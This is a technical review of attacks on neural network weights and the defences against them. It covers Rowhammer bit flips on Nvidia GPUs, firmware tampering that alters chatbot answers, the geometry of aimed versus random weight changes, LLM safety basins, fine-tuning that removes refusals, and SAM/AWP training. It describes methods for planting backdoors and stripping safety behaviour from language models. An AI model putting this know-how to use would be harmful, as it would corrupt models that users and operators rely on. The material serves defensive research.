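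But an attacker who targets the page tables needs only one usable error. When two bits flip, the corrupted data stays available for about 10 milliseconds before the card stops, and Lin and colleagues needed less than one millisecond to take over the computer. Finding a suitable error took them about four days, and the attack took under two minutes. They did this on a single-user machine with its IOMMU off. The silent error let them do the same with the IOMMU on. They didn't alter a model, although an attacker with full control of the computer could.

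An attacker can also shut the card down by triggering ECC's response to errors it can't correct. Hammering the A6000 caused about one such error per hour. If each error takes a shared server out of service for about 20 minutes, as Lin and colleagues estimate from earlier work, the card is unavailable for about 5.5 hours a day.

ECC uses 6.25% of the card's memory, and in the GPUHammer study it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. Operators often leave it off. Lin and colleagues rented the other three vulnerable cards from a cloud provider that offered no way to switch it on, so how those cards behave with ECC on is unknown. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* nevertheless reports that the attack defeated ECC on all four.

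Nvidia changed its advice in August 2026. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for researchers, Nvidia now warns that ECC is not a complete fix by itself and advises operators to combine it with IOMMU isolation, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares each card. A driver update doesn't solve the problem. IOMMU isolation would have blocked the double-flip version of the attack, but not the version that used the silent error. An attacker facing both protections has to find a rare triple flip in the right place, and Lin and colleagues found one in four banks.

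### Which memory is vulnerable

The vulnerable cards all belong to Nvidia's Ampere generation and use GDDR6 memory. The flips per gigabyte in the table are estimates from four memory banks on each card.

| Card | Memory | Flips per gigabyte, ECC off |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | GDDR6 | 72,768 |
| RTX A4500 | GDDR6 | 75,024 |
| RTX A5000 | GDDR6 | 377,552 |
| RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | 114,488 |
| RTX 3080 (laptop), A10, L4, L40, Ada workstation cards | GDDR6 | none found |
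| RTX 4090 | GDDR6X | none found |
| A30 | HBM2 | none found |
| A100 | HBM2e | none found (GPUHammer only) |

Neither study flipped a bit in the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used in Nvidia's most powerful data-centre cards, but that doesn't prove the memory is safe. Lin and colleagues tested only one gigabyte on each of the other cards, with patterns they had developed for the vulnerable ones. GPUHammer, which tested the A100, was a far weaker attack than GPUThor. The GPUHammer paper also cites laboratory tests on special equipment in which bits in HBM2 chips began to flip after about 20,000 openings.

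Newer HBM and GDDR7 chips have built-in error correction, which can hide single flips from an attacker but can still fail when several bits in a block flip. Some data-centre cards also confine an uncorrectable error to the program that encountered it, so other users' programs keep running.

Isolating customers from one another is a more direct protection. If each customer has a whole card, or a separate section of a card's memory channels, the attacker's rows and the victim's rows never lie next to each other, so one customer cannot hammer another's weights. The operator gives up the savings of finer sharing. Isolation also does not stop the single-user attack that GPUThor demonstrates, which needs only a malicious program on the machine.

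### Changing weights without Rowhammer

An attacker who gets into the software around a model can change its weights directly. On 29 October 2026, Eclypsium, which sells hardware and firmware security products, published a demonstration of this on Nvidia equipment. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that the researchers altered weights remotely to raise the probability that a model gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, an altered model told a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium says the attack takes under a minute and that users would notice nothing.

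*Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) describes tampering through the machine's software and firmware, without disturbing memory cells. It reports that the easiest target was the host computer, including its operating system and graphics drivers. An intruder can reach the weights through any one of these components.

Nvidia's spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of such hypothetical scenarios and that strong protections on memory access block these routes. Nvidia had also worked with the company on the demonstration, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026). Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the result, although 何 reports that two independent hardware-security specialists endorsed the findings. The two examples show that someone with deep access to a machine can steer a model's answers, which follows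 almost directly from having that access. They are weaker evidence about how easily an outsider could get that access.

### Checks on a running model

An operator can detect changed weights with a checksum, a short number computed from the weights that almost always changes if they do. The operator computes it at the start, then recomputes it later and compares the two. Rowhammer changes the copy in memory but leaves the file on disk intact, so the check has to cover the copy in memory, and reloading the model from disk removes the damage.

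The overhead of checking the weights depends on how often the operator does it. An 8-billion-weight model in 16-bit form occupies 16 gigabytes, which an RTX A6000 can read in about 0.02 seconds at its rated 768 gigabytes per second. One check a minute would take well under a thousandth of the card's time. But a language model reads nearly all its weights for every token, so checking before each token could double the time the card spends reading memory.

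An attacker cannot get past a good checksum by flipping more bits, but can act between two checks, corrupt the code that does the checking, or, with control of the whole computer, replace the stored checksum. *BitShield* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) addresses the attack on the checking code. It protects networks compiled into stand-alone programs, where flipping a bit of the program can do as much harm as flipping a weight. It ties the checks into the network's computation, so damaging them disturbs the result and reveals the attack. The paper reports that it stopped 97.5% of attacks on average, including attacks by someone who knew the defence, and slowed the network by about 2.5%.

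The range limits on weights described earlier take even less computation, just a quick comparison per weight. But an attacker who knows the limits can stay within them without extra flips, as Guo and colleagues did with language models. Limits on a layer's outputs can protect better, as ReLU6 did in one digit classifier, though that test covered only single flips.

Once a language model has started to misbehave, Karamat and colleagues' BitFlipScope looks for the damaged block by comparing the model's internal values with those of a clean copy. If there is no clean copy, it disturbs each block in turn and looks for an unusual effect on the loss. An operator who has a clean copy can usually just reload it, so the method is most useful for finding out what went wrong. It doesn't prevent flips, and it might miss a backdoor that hardly affects the model's ordinary behaviour.

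Keeping the model out of weak memory pages removes the flips. When Roy and colleagues did this on the Micron module, clean accuracy returned to 91% and only the trigger's own effect remained. The operator has to map the memory first and exclude every weak page from storing the model, which would rule out 7.1% of the SK Hynix module but 60.9% of the Samsung one. Avoiding only the pages with the most flippable bits would exclude less memory, but an attacker who knew of the policy could plan an attack using the weak pages still in use.

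### Making the network itself harder to break

Aegis, a defence by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, is designed to counter attacks that make a network give an answer the attacker has chosen. It attaches small extra classifiers to the hidden layers and randomly selects which of them may classify each input. Flips in the last layer have no effect on inputs classified before that layer. The extra classifiers are also trained on simulated bit flips. In the study's tests, Aegis lowered the success rates of several attacks by a factor of 5 to 10. The operator has to train and store the extra classifiers, but inputs classified early need less computation.

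The random choice is meant to hinder attackers who know the design, because they can't predict which classifier's output will be used and have to corrupt several at once. They might still look for flips in the early layers, whose output feeds every later classifier. Aegis is built for classifiers that give one label per input, and adapting it to a language model that produces thousands of tokens would be a different problem.

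Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, train the network to tolerate flips anywhere in its weights. Their original motive was to save energy. A chip that runs at a lower voltage uses less power but makes random errors in its memory. At each training step they make a copy of the quantized weights, flip some of its bits, and update the undamaged weights with the slopes from both versions:

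new weight = old weight − step size × (slope without flips + slope with flips)

The flips can be random or chosen by an attack. The method also clips every weight to a narrow range during training, for instance between −0.1 and 0.1. Clipping helps because training still pushes the network toward confident predictions, and without large weights it has to spread each decision over many small ones, so each weight matters less. The narrow range by itself gives an 8-bit network little protection, because the scale shrinks along with the weights and a top-bit flip is still just as large relative to the range.

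A CIFAR-10 classifier trained against adversarial bit flips still labelled about 74% of test images correctly after an attacker chose up to 320 bits to flip, while an ordinary one fell to chance. Rakin and colleagues usually needed about 20 flips or fewer to ruin their CIFAR-10 classifiers, although the networks and attacks differ. Training against random errors let 8-bit networks run on 20% less energy while losing at most 0.8 points of accuracy. Both kinds of training need a second gradient calculation at each step, and the adversarial kind also needs a search for harmful flips.

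Stutz and colleagues rightly tested their networks against attacks that used full knowledge of the weights. But as the Qwen-1.8B case showed, robustness against one search doesn't guarantee robustness against a better one. There is also no comparable evidence that this training would protect a large language model, whose super activations depend on the kind of concentration that clipping discourages.

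### How likely is such an attack?

The Rowhammer attacks described here are all demonstrations by researchers. The most exposed target is a publicly available model on a shared workstation card with GDDR6 memory and ECC turned off, where anyone who rents time can run a program. An attacker can easily destroy the accuracy of such a model, as GPUHammer showed with a handful of random tries. A reliable backdoor takes much more preparation, because the attacker has to map the memory and fit the backdoor to it. A secret model running alone on a data-centre card is a far less promising target.

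Most attackers who want to change a model have simpler options than flipping bits in memory. They can publish an altered copy for others to download, poison the training data, or break into the software that serves the model. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reports that researchers used a flaw in Nvidia's NemoClaw software to reach Ollama, a program that runs models locally, and persistently change a model's behaviour. The attack did not depend on weak memory cells, and Nvidia patched the flaw.

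Rowhammer is most attractive to an attacker who can run a program on the machine but can't find such a flaw, or who wants to leave no trace on disk. Even then, the page-table attacks offer more than flipping weights one by one, because they give the attacker control of the computer, including the ability to change the model.

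## Why does an aimed weight change do so much more harm than a random one?

The harm from an attack on a network's weights depends much more on which weights change, and in which direction, than on the size of the change. This is true whether attackers reach the weights through Rowhammer or through the model file. Thirteen chosen bit flips ruined a classifier that a hundred random flips barely affected, and Yu, Wang and Gao found a similar contrast when many weights were changed at once. For small changes, simple algebra explains most of the difference.

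### Many small changes that add up

Suppose an attacker may move each weight by at most *e*. The rise in loss is roughly the sum of slope times change, so it is largest if every weight moves by the full *e*, upwards where the slope is positive and downwards where it is negative, because every product in the sum is then positive:

rise from an aimed change = e × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₖ|)

Here g₁ to gₖ are the slopes of the k weights, and the bars remove any minus signs.

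A random change of the same size moves each weight up or down by *e* on the toss of a coin. About half of the products are positive and half negative, so they largely cancel. The average effect is zero, and a typical effect, up or down, is

typical effect of a random change = e × √(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₖ²)

The square root is the Euclidean length of the gradient.

If a million weights all have slopes of size 0.0001 and *e* is 0.001, the aimed change raises the loss by 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. The random change typically moves it by 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001, and is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it. The aimed change is a thousand times as strong, and a thousand is the square root of the number of weights. This is the largest gap possible for a million weights, and it occurs only when all the slopes are the same size. If one weight had all the slope, a random change would move the loss as much as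 an aimed one, but would lower it half the time.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* pointed out that tiny, aimed changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a neuron's output, whereas random noise tends to cancel. The same argument applies to weights. A typical ImageNet classifier reads about 150,000 pixel values but has millions of weights, so small changes to the weights have even more room to add up.

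This also means nobody will find the aimed change by luck. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared the first-order rise in loss from a random weight change with the largest rise that a change of the same Euclidean length could cause. With a million weights, a random change typically achieves about 0.1% of that maximum. By their formula, the chance that it achieves even 1% is less than one in 10²².

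### Curvature at a minimum

At an exact minimum of the training loss every slope is zero, so the harm depends on curvature. Changing a single weight raises the loss by about ½*hd*², as in the calculation for sign flips. When many weights change at once, the harm depends on the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives with one row and one column per weight. Its diagonal entries are the curvatures for the individual weights, and its other entries measure how changing one weight alters the slope for another.

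These interactions disappear if we describe the change in terms of a particular set of perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors of the Hessian. The curvature along each one is its eigenvalue, λ. If a change moves the weights by c₁ along the first direction, c₂ along the second, and so on, then

rise in loss ≈ ½ × (λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + … + λₖcₖ²)

A change of length *r* does the most harm when it lies entirely along the direction with the largest eigenvalue, where it raises the loss by ½ × largest eigenvalue × r². A random change is spread almost evenly over all k directions, so it raises the loss by about ½ × average eigenvalue × r².

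Suppose that, of a million eigenvalues, ten are 100 and the rest are 0.001. A weight change of length 0.1 in the worst direction adds ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5 to the loss. The average eigenvalue is about 0.002, so a random change of the same length adds about 0.00001. The worst direction therefore does 50,000 times as much harm. Because the harm grows with the square of the length, a random change would have to be about 220 times longer to match it.

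Researchers call the rise under random changes average-case sharpness and the rise under the most harmful change worst-case sharpness. *Adversarial Parameter Defense by Multi-Step Risk Minimization* (2021), a follow-up to the work by Sun and colleagues, defines a measure of each. The network in this example has very low average-case sharpness and very high worst-case sharpness.

### Measured curvature

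The Hessian of a model with 150 million weights has more than 10¹⁶ entries, too many to store. But a computer can multiply the Hessian by any one direction with about as much computation as a few gradient calculations, and a series of such products is enough to estimate its eigenvalues. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, used 1,200 products per estimate on a language model of this size, which let them measure eigenvalues down to about a millionth of the largest.

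The eigenvalues often fell into two groups, one large and one small in value. There were about as many large eigenvalues as tokens in the model's vocabulary (8,192), and their directions lay mostly in the last layer, which scores each token. The remaining directions were spread over all kinds of layers, and their curvature fell steadily with rank. Earlier studies of image classifiers, which Meterez and colleagues review, similarly found about as many unusually large eigenvalues as classes.

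In the second group, the curvature was roughly inversely proportional to rank, at least for the Gauss-Newton matrix, a version of the Hessian that leaves out negative curvature. By a rough calculation, a change along the steepest direction would do about 8 million times as much harm as a random one if this pattern held across all directions, and about 1,700 times as much if the first 8,192 directions were equally steep and the decline began after them. The contrast is large in both cases, but its size depends heavily on how many steep directions there are.

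Ordinary training rules out extremely steep directions but leaves other steep ones in place, because gradient descent is stable up to a limit on curvature. In a direction with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − step size × λ. The distance shrinks as long as λ is below 2 divided by the step size. Above that limit, each step overshoots by more than the last. With a step size of 0.02 the limit is 100, the value in the example above. Meterez and colleagues cite earlier work in which the largest eigenvalue typically rose during training until it reached the limit, then stayed near it. Their own tests suggest that language models also train close to the edge of stability, although with small batches, random variation between batches makes training unstable at lower curvature.

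Real models also have negative eigenvalues, meaning the loss curves downwards in some directions. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, found very large negative eigenvalues when they ran OpenAI's 120-billion-weight open model on Wikipedia text, so the model was not at a minimum for that text. They used only ten products and don't know what data OpenAI trained the model on, so they call the result indicative.

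Their tests on smaller models also show that layers interact strongly. When they ignored these interactions in a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights, the error was on average 94% as large as the correct result. The harm from changing two layers together can therefore differ greatly from the sum of the harms from changing each one alone. This fits the earlier finding that attackers do better when they recalculate the gradient after each round of flips.

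Approximating the loss by its slopes and curvature works quite well near the end of training. From checkpoints 90% of the way through, Meterez and colleagues' approximation predicted the further fall in loss to within a tenth for at least another 8% of the training budget. From checkpoints in the first half, it stayed that accurate for less than 2% of the budget. But these tests followed the path that training takes, and an attacker deliberately leaves that path.

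### Aimed and random changes compared

Sun and colleagues compared random and aimed changes on trained networks. The random change moved every weight up or down by a fixed amount, and the aimed change moved each weight by the same amount in the direction of its slope. The table shows the accuracy of an image classifier, ResNet-34, and the BLEU score of a transformer that translates German into English. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. "Unchanged" means a difference of less than 0.1.

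| Change to each weight | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, aimed | Translation, random | Translation, aimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 72.5% | 35.3 | 35.3 |
| 0.0001 | unchanged | 62.2% | unchanged | 35.2 |
| 0.001 | unchanged | 22.2% | unchanged | 33.6 |
| 0.01 | 30.3% | 0.1% | 34.8 | 0.2 |

On ImageNet, a random change had to be roughly ten times as large as an aimed one to do similar damage. The first-order formula allows a ratio of up to about 4,700, the square root of ResNet-34's roughly 22 million weights. One likely reason the measured ratio is so much smaller is that large random changes do their harm through curvature, whose effect grows with the square of the change's size, so the gap narrows as changes get larger. The aimed change also came from a single gradient calculation, and a longer search might have found a more harmful one.

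Sun and colleagues also limited the change to 100 weights, which is closer to a bit-flip attack. Moving the 100 weights with the steepest slopes by 1 each reduced ResNet-34 to 0.1% accuracy. Moving 100 random weights by 1 had no measurable effect, but moving them by 10 also ruined the network.

The most sensitive weights in both networks were in the normalization layers. In ResNet-34, early layers were more sensitive than late ones, as Rakin and colleagues had found with bit flips in VGG16. In the transformer's decoder, which generates the translation, late layers were more sensitive.

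Sun and colleagues conclude that the loss landscape around a trained network is "generally flattish except for certain steep directions". They suggest training networks to avoid those directions, which is also the idea behind sharpness-aware minimization (SAM).

### When the attacker has a different objective

At the end of training, the gradient is close to zero only for the training loss. An attacker who wants a backdoor minimizes a different loss, which training never lowered, so the gradient of that loss can still be large.

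Suppose the attack loss has a gradient of length 5 and the ordinary loss has the eigenvalues from the earlier example. A change of length 0.1 straight down the attack gradient lowers the attack loss by about 0.5. The ordinary loss has no slope here, so it rises only because of curvature. If the change avoids the ten steep directions, the rise is ½ × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000005. Otherwise, the attacker can subtract the parts of the change that lie along those ten directions. The attack loss then falls only slightly less, unless most of the attack gradient lies in those directions.

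In this example, the attacker makes a lot of progress while the ordinary loss hardly changes. The same reasoning probably explains much of the success of the dense backdoors described earlier. It also means that a flat ordinary loss doesn't protect a network by itself. Flat directions help an attacker who wants to go unnoticed, because moving the weights along them doesn't reduce ordinary accuracy.

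### Why bit flips don't fit the formulas

The slope and curvature at the trained weights describe the loss only near those weights. Most harmful bit flips move a weight much further, to where both may be entirely different, so progressive bit search has to measure the loss after each trial flip.

The formulas still help explain why random flips have such uneven effects. For small changes at a minimum of the loss, changing one random weight does the same harm on average as a random change of equal length spread over all the weights. But the spread-out change does close to the average harm nearly every time, while the harm from changing one weight ranges from almost none to severe. Many random trials can therefore look harmless even if a few weights are critical. For floating-point flips, the odds of severe harm depend much more on the number format, as shown by the earlier finding that nearly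 half of all weights are vulnerable.

### Flat basins in language models

Language models have so many weights that one might expect random changes to miss the steep directions almost entirely. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this on four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They changed each model's weights in random directions, scaling the change in each layer to the size of that layer's weights, and counted how many of 80 harmful requests the model answered.

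All four models kept refusing within a certain distance of their original weights, then abruptly stopped. Peng and colleagues call this safe region a safety basin. *AsFT* (2025), which tries to keep fine-tuning inside such a basin, defines it as the range of steps along two random directions for which the attack success rate stays below a threshold. That definition doesn't cover deliberately chosen directions.

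The test counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, so nonsense would have counted too. But Peng and colleagues report that the models still wrote fluently after they stopped refusing. Accuracy on exam questions, by contrast, was highest at the original weights and declined gradually as the change grew.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found basins for other abilities as well. (This is a different team from the one behind ProFlip.) They added random noise to every weight of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model, all trained to follow instructions. They then tested general knowledge, mathematics, programming and refusal of harmful requests. In Qwen2.5-7B, the refusal score stayed at 100% with noise of up to 0.001 per weight, and the mathematics and knowledge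 scores stayed at 84% and 76% up to 0.0015. Programming declined sooner:

| Noise per weight | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming score | 88% | 89% | 86% | 80% | 74% | 45% | 0% |

The flat floor of a basin comes partly from how the tests score answers. If noise lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss rises from about 0.1 to 0.5, but the model still gives that answer and receives full credit. When Chen and colleagues used a likelihood-based score, the floor disappeared and performance changed smoothly. They think this explains why Peng and colleagues saw a gradual decline in accuracy.

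They also argue that scoring can't be the whole explanation. In one test, they asked noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B for help breaking into a government database. The noise changed the wording of the refusals, but every copy still refused. This is only one request, and refusing it is easy for a well-trained model.

Larger models had wider basins. Qwen2.5-0.5B had no clear flat region, and the 32-billion-weight version's basins were nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight version's. The difference is greater in Euclidean length, because the same noise per weight adds up over more weights. Twice the noise per weight, in a model with more than four times as many weights, makes a change over four times as long. Peng and colleagues also found a wider safety basin in a larger model.

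The evidence that longer training widens basins is mixed. Chen and colleagues report that basins gradually widened during pre-training. But *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that the longer a model had trained, the more the same amount of noise raised its perplexity. Both findings could be correct, since a model with noise added can still improve during training if the gains from training outpace the growing harm from noise. The 2025 study observed this early in training.

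### What the 99% claim means

A few random directions might not represent a space with billions of dimensions, so Chen and colleagues add a statistical test. They state with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's refusal score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01.

The sample size needed for such a test doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, for the same reason that an opinion poll doesn't need a larger sample in a larger country. By their method, 51 random directions without a failure would be enough to support the claim, but they give a sample size of 100,000.

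The noise level is harder to accept because, in the paper's own results for the same model, the refusal score was constant only up to 0.001 and the programming score had fallen to zero by 0.006. The paper also gives the noise level for another calculation as 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another. It may use more than one scale, so the shapes of the basins are better supported than their exact widths.

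Even with the correct noise level, the claim would apply only to random directions. Up to a tenth of directions could still do harm. More sampling could lower that limit but wouldn't rule out an aimed attack, because a steep direction can exist even if a random draw has practically no chance of coming near it.

### Cliffs and fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues looked for such directions by using gradients to find the most harmful change of the same length as the random one. All three models had lost every ability at the smallest step they plotted. A model can therefore sit in a basin along random directions and still lose all its abilities after a small step in the worst direction. The plots don't include smaller steps, so they don't show how small a step is enough.

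Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on new data, also follows gradients, but usually with a harmless aim. Chen and colleagues compared three cases in Qwen2.5-7B:

- Moving towards the developer's own long-context version, which they treat as trained on similar data, looked much like moving in a random direction.
- Moving in the direction of one pass of training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, gave narrower basins with steeper sides.
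- Moving in the direction of ten steps of training on harmful requests and compliant answers quickly removed safety, while knowledge, mathematics and programming held up.

In the third case, the model had learned to begin its answers with "Sure, here is". Chen and colleagues describe harmful fine-tuning as moving along nearly worst-case directions, but their result supports this only for safety. If the direction had been nearly the worst one for every ability, the other scores would have collapsed too. The result fits the earlier description of an attacker who has a steep gradient on one objective and does little harm to the others.

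Peng and colleagues had already shown that this takes little data. Training Llama-2-7B-chat on ten harmful examples for five passes raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 0.2% to 85.2%. Training on harmful examples alone moved the model out of the basin, but when they trained it on 100 harmful examples mixed with 100 safe ones, it stayed inside and the share remained close to zero.

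Narrow training can also move a model in a direction that harms safety, even when the training data contains no harmful requests. Chen and colleagues computed gradients from two sets of programming examples, one with secretly insecure code and one with secure code. The safety basin was much narrower along the insecure direction than along the secure one, but the basin for general knowledge was about as wide along both. They offer this as an explanation for emergent misalignment, a 2025 finding that models trained on insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The explanation is partial at best, because their safety test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, and many of the worrying answers were responses to innocent ones.

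A harmful model can also stay harmful when its weights are changed at random. *HarmRLVR* (2025) used reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards, to make a model harmful. Random changes to the resulting weights almost always left the attack success rate high. Adding noise therefore doesn't necessarily restore safe behaviour, and robustness to noise isn't evidence that a model is safe.

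Noise can, however, disrupt attacks that depend on the exact weights. Peng and colleagues found that slight random changes to a model's weights stopped some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals. Their test on Llama-2 used only six prompts, and an attacker could design new prompts to work on several noisy copies of the model at once.

### How much does a wide basin guarantee?

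Chen and colleagues also give a bound on the damage from any change to the weights, including the most harmful one. They take it from randomized smoothing, a method that other researchers developed to protect classifiers against altered inputs. The idea is to add fresh random noise of size σ to every weight before running the model, and to consider the average score over many such noisy copies. If that average is p to begin with, then after the weights move by a Euclidean distance D it is at least

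Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the original weights, and moving the weights moves the cloud. If the move is much shorter than the cloud's width in that direction, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely and contain nearly the same models, so their average scores can't differ much.

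For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues use noise of 0.003 per weight and an average safety score of 0.9. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the guaranteed score falls to Φ(0) = 0.5 when D is 1.28 × 0.003, or about 0.0038. The table compares this distance with others in the same model. Every row except the last comes from Chen and colleagues' measurements.

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|
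| To Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a different pre-trained model | 1,821 |
| Random noise of 0.003 per weight | 251 |
| To the official long-context version | 152 |
| Between the base and instruction-following versions | 26 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, lower learning rate | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful requests | 0.071 |
| Guaranteed score falls to 0.5 | 0.0038 |

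The model tolerates random noise about 65,000 times as large as the weight change at which the guaranteed score falls to one half. Even the shortest fine-tuning run moved the weights almost 20 times as far as that change, and the guaranteed score at that distance is practically zero. Flipping the leftmost bit in the 8-bit example moves one weight by 1.28, over 300 times the distance at which the guaranteed score falls to one half. Chen and colleagues list a guaranteed region of 0.01, but by their own formula the guaranteed score there is only about 2%.

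A larger σ would help, but probably not enough. With noise of 0.03, the guaranteed score after the harmful fine-tuning would be about 14%. Guaranteeing 50% would require noise of about 0.055 per weight with the average score still at 0.9, but the programming score had already fallen to zero at 0.006.

The bound is weak for the same reason that aimed changes are strong. Noise of 0.003 per weight has a total length of about 251 across 7 billion weights (0.003 times the square root of 7 billion). But in any single direction the noise is only about 0.003 in size, and a worst-case change needs only one direction. In a larger model, the same noise per weight has a greater total length, but the guarantee improves only if the model also tolerates more noise per weight. The bound is already the best possible given only the noise level and the average score, so a stronger guarantee would need more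 information about how the model behaves.

Chen and colleagues agree that ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights far beyond the guaranteed region. They argue that it usually does little harm anyway, because training meant to improve a model should damage its existing abilities less than random noise of the same length. Their Alpaca result is a reason not to rely on this, since that training was not meant to cause harm but still moved the weights in a more damaging direction than a random one.

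The guarantee also covers only the average over noisy copies, so a model could fail at its exact weights even if most of the noisy copies around it pass. Chen and colleagues propose running a single noisy copy, which they report gives results similar to many in practice. Their formula for how far that copy's score may fall below the average requires a limit on how fast the score can change with the weights. A test that marks each answer right or wrong has no such limit, because a tiny change in the weights can flip an answer. An operator who wanted the guarantee would have to run the model with added noise, which at 0.003 per weight lowered Qwen2.5-7B's programming score from 88% to 80%.

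## What happens when training itself uses adversarial weight perturbations?

A wide loss basin protects a network from random weight changes but not from adversarial ones. Developers can defend against adversarial changes by including them in training. At each step, the training program looks for a small weight change that raises the loss, computes the gradient at the altered weights, and uses it to update the original weights.

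Two methods from 2020 made training with adversarial weight perturbations popular. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) was meant to improve accuracy on new data, and Adversarial Weight Perturbation (AWP) was meant to improve resistance to altered images. Neither was designed to stop attacks on weights, but both run a small attack on the weights at every training step, so their results are also evidence about how common harmful directions are and whether training can remove them.

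### The loss at the worst nearby point

Ordinary training looks for weights *w* with a low loss. The new objective is

minimize over w: the largest value of loss(w + v), for any change v within a budget

The inner search is the attack, which looks for the perturbation *v* that raises the loss most. The outer search is the training, which adjusts the weights *w* to reduce the loss under that attack. This loss equals the ordinary loss plus the rise that *v* causes, so the objective penalizes both the ordinary loss and its worst-case sharpness.

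Finding the exact worst change at every step would take far too long. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, approximate it with one gradient. If the budget is a Euclidean length ρ, the most harmful small change points straight along the gradient *g*:

v = ρ × g / (length of g)

One SAM step therefore

1. computes the gradient on a batch of training data;
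2. scales it to length ρ and adds it to the weights;
3. computes a second gradient at the altered weights;
4. goes back to the original weights and moves them against the second gradient.

A toy network has an input of 1 and two positive weights, *a* and *b*, and outputs their product. The correct output is 1, and the loss is ½(*ab* − 1)². Every pair with a product of 1 has zero loss, including (1, 1) and (2, 0.5), so the minima form a curve. The slope of the loss is (*ab* − 1) × *b* for *a* and (*ab* − 1) × *a* for *b*. In this example, training is at *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.6, with a perturbation budget of 0.1 and a step size of 0.1.

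| Stage | a | b | Loss | Slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2 | 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.12, 0.40 |
| Altered weights | 2.029 | 0.696 | 0.085 | 0.286, 0.835 |
| After the SAM step | 1.971 | 0.517 | 0.0002 | |
| After an ordinary step instead | 1.988 | 0.560 | 0.006 | |

SAM's first step is mostly a longer version of an ordinary one, and the more important difference appears later. Ordinary gradient descent stops near (1.97, 0.51), where the slopes are zero. SAM keeps moving because the altered weights always lie up the side of the valley. Its steps move the weights back and forth across the valley and slowly along it towards (1, 1). On the way, the curvature across the valley floor, *a*² + *b*², falls from about 4.2 to 2.

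### What SAM gained

SAM needs two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training. Foret and colleagues therefore let ordinary training make up to twice as many passes through the data in their CIFAR experiments. SAM still lowered the error rate of a WideResNet (a ResNet with wider layers) from 2.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.1% to 12.8% on CIFAR-100. The next table gives error rates on ImageNet.

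| Passes through the data | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, SAM | ResNet-152, ordinary | ResNet-152, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22.9% | 22.5% | 20.4% | 19.2% |
| 200 | 22.3% | 21.4% | 20.3% | 18.5% |
| 400 | 22.3% | 20.9% | 20.9% | 18.4% |

Each SAM result uses the same amount of computation as the ordinary training result one row further down. Compared this way, SAM is slightly worse on ResNet-50 at 100 passes and better in the other three cases. Its advantage grows with longer training, where the ordinary ResNet-152 starts to get worse.

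SAM helped much more when some of the training labels were wrong. With 40% of CIFAR-10's training labels changed at random, a ResNet-32 reached 68.8% accuracy on correctly labelled test images with ordinary training and 93.4% with SAM. Weight perturbations aren't the only way to resist bad labels, since Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, reached 90.0% in the same experiment.

SAM also flattened the loss as intended. In a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was about 24 after ordinary training and 1.0 after SAM.

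### Perturbing images and weights together

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020) builds on adversarial training, which trains a network on altered images so that it learns to resist them. This training overfits badly. A ResNet-18 that resisted attacks on 84% of its CIFAR-10 training images resisted them on only 43% of test images.

AWP adds a second attack, on the weights:

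minimize over w: the largest value, over v, of the average over images of [the largest loss(w + v) for any permitted change to the image]

Each image has its own perturbation, but all the images in a batch share one weight perturbation. Wu and colleagues limit the change separately in each layer *l*, to a fraction γ of the length of that layer's weights:

length of v_l ≤ γ × length of w_l

With γ = 0.005, a layer whose weights have a norm of 20 may change by up to 0.1. A single limit for the whole network would be too loose for some layers and too tight for others, because weight sizes differ between layers.

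In its default form, AWP

1. takes ten gradient steps on the pixels of each image, changing no pixel by more than 8 levels out of 255;
2. takes one gradient step on the weights to raise the loss on the altered images, keeping each layer within its budget;
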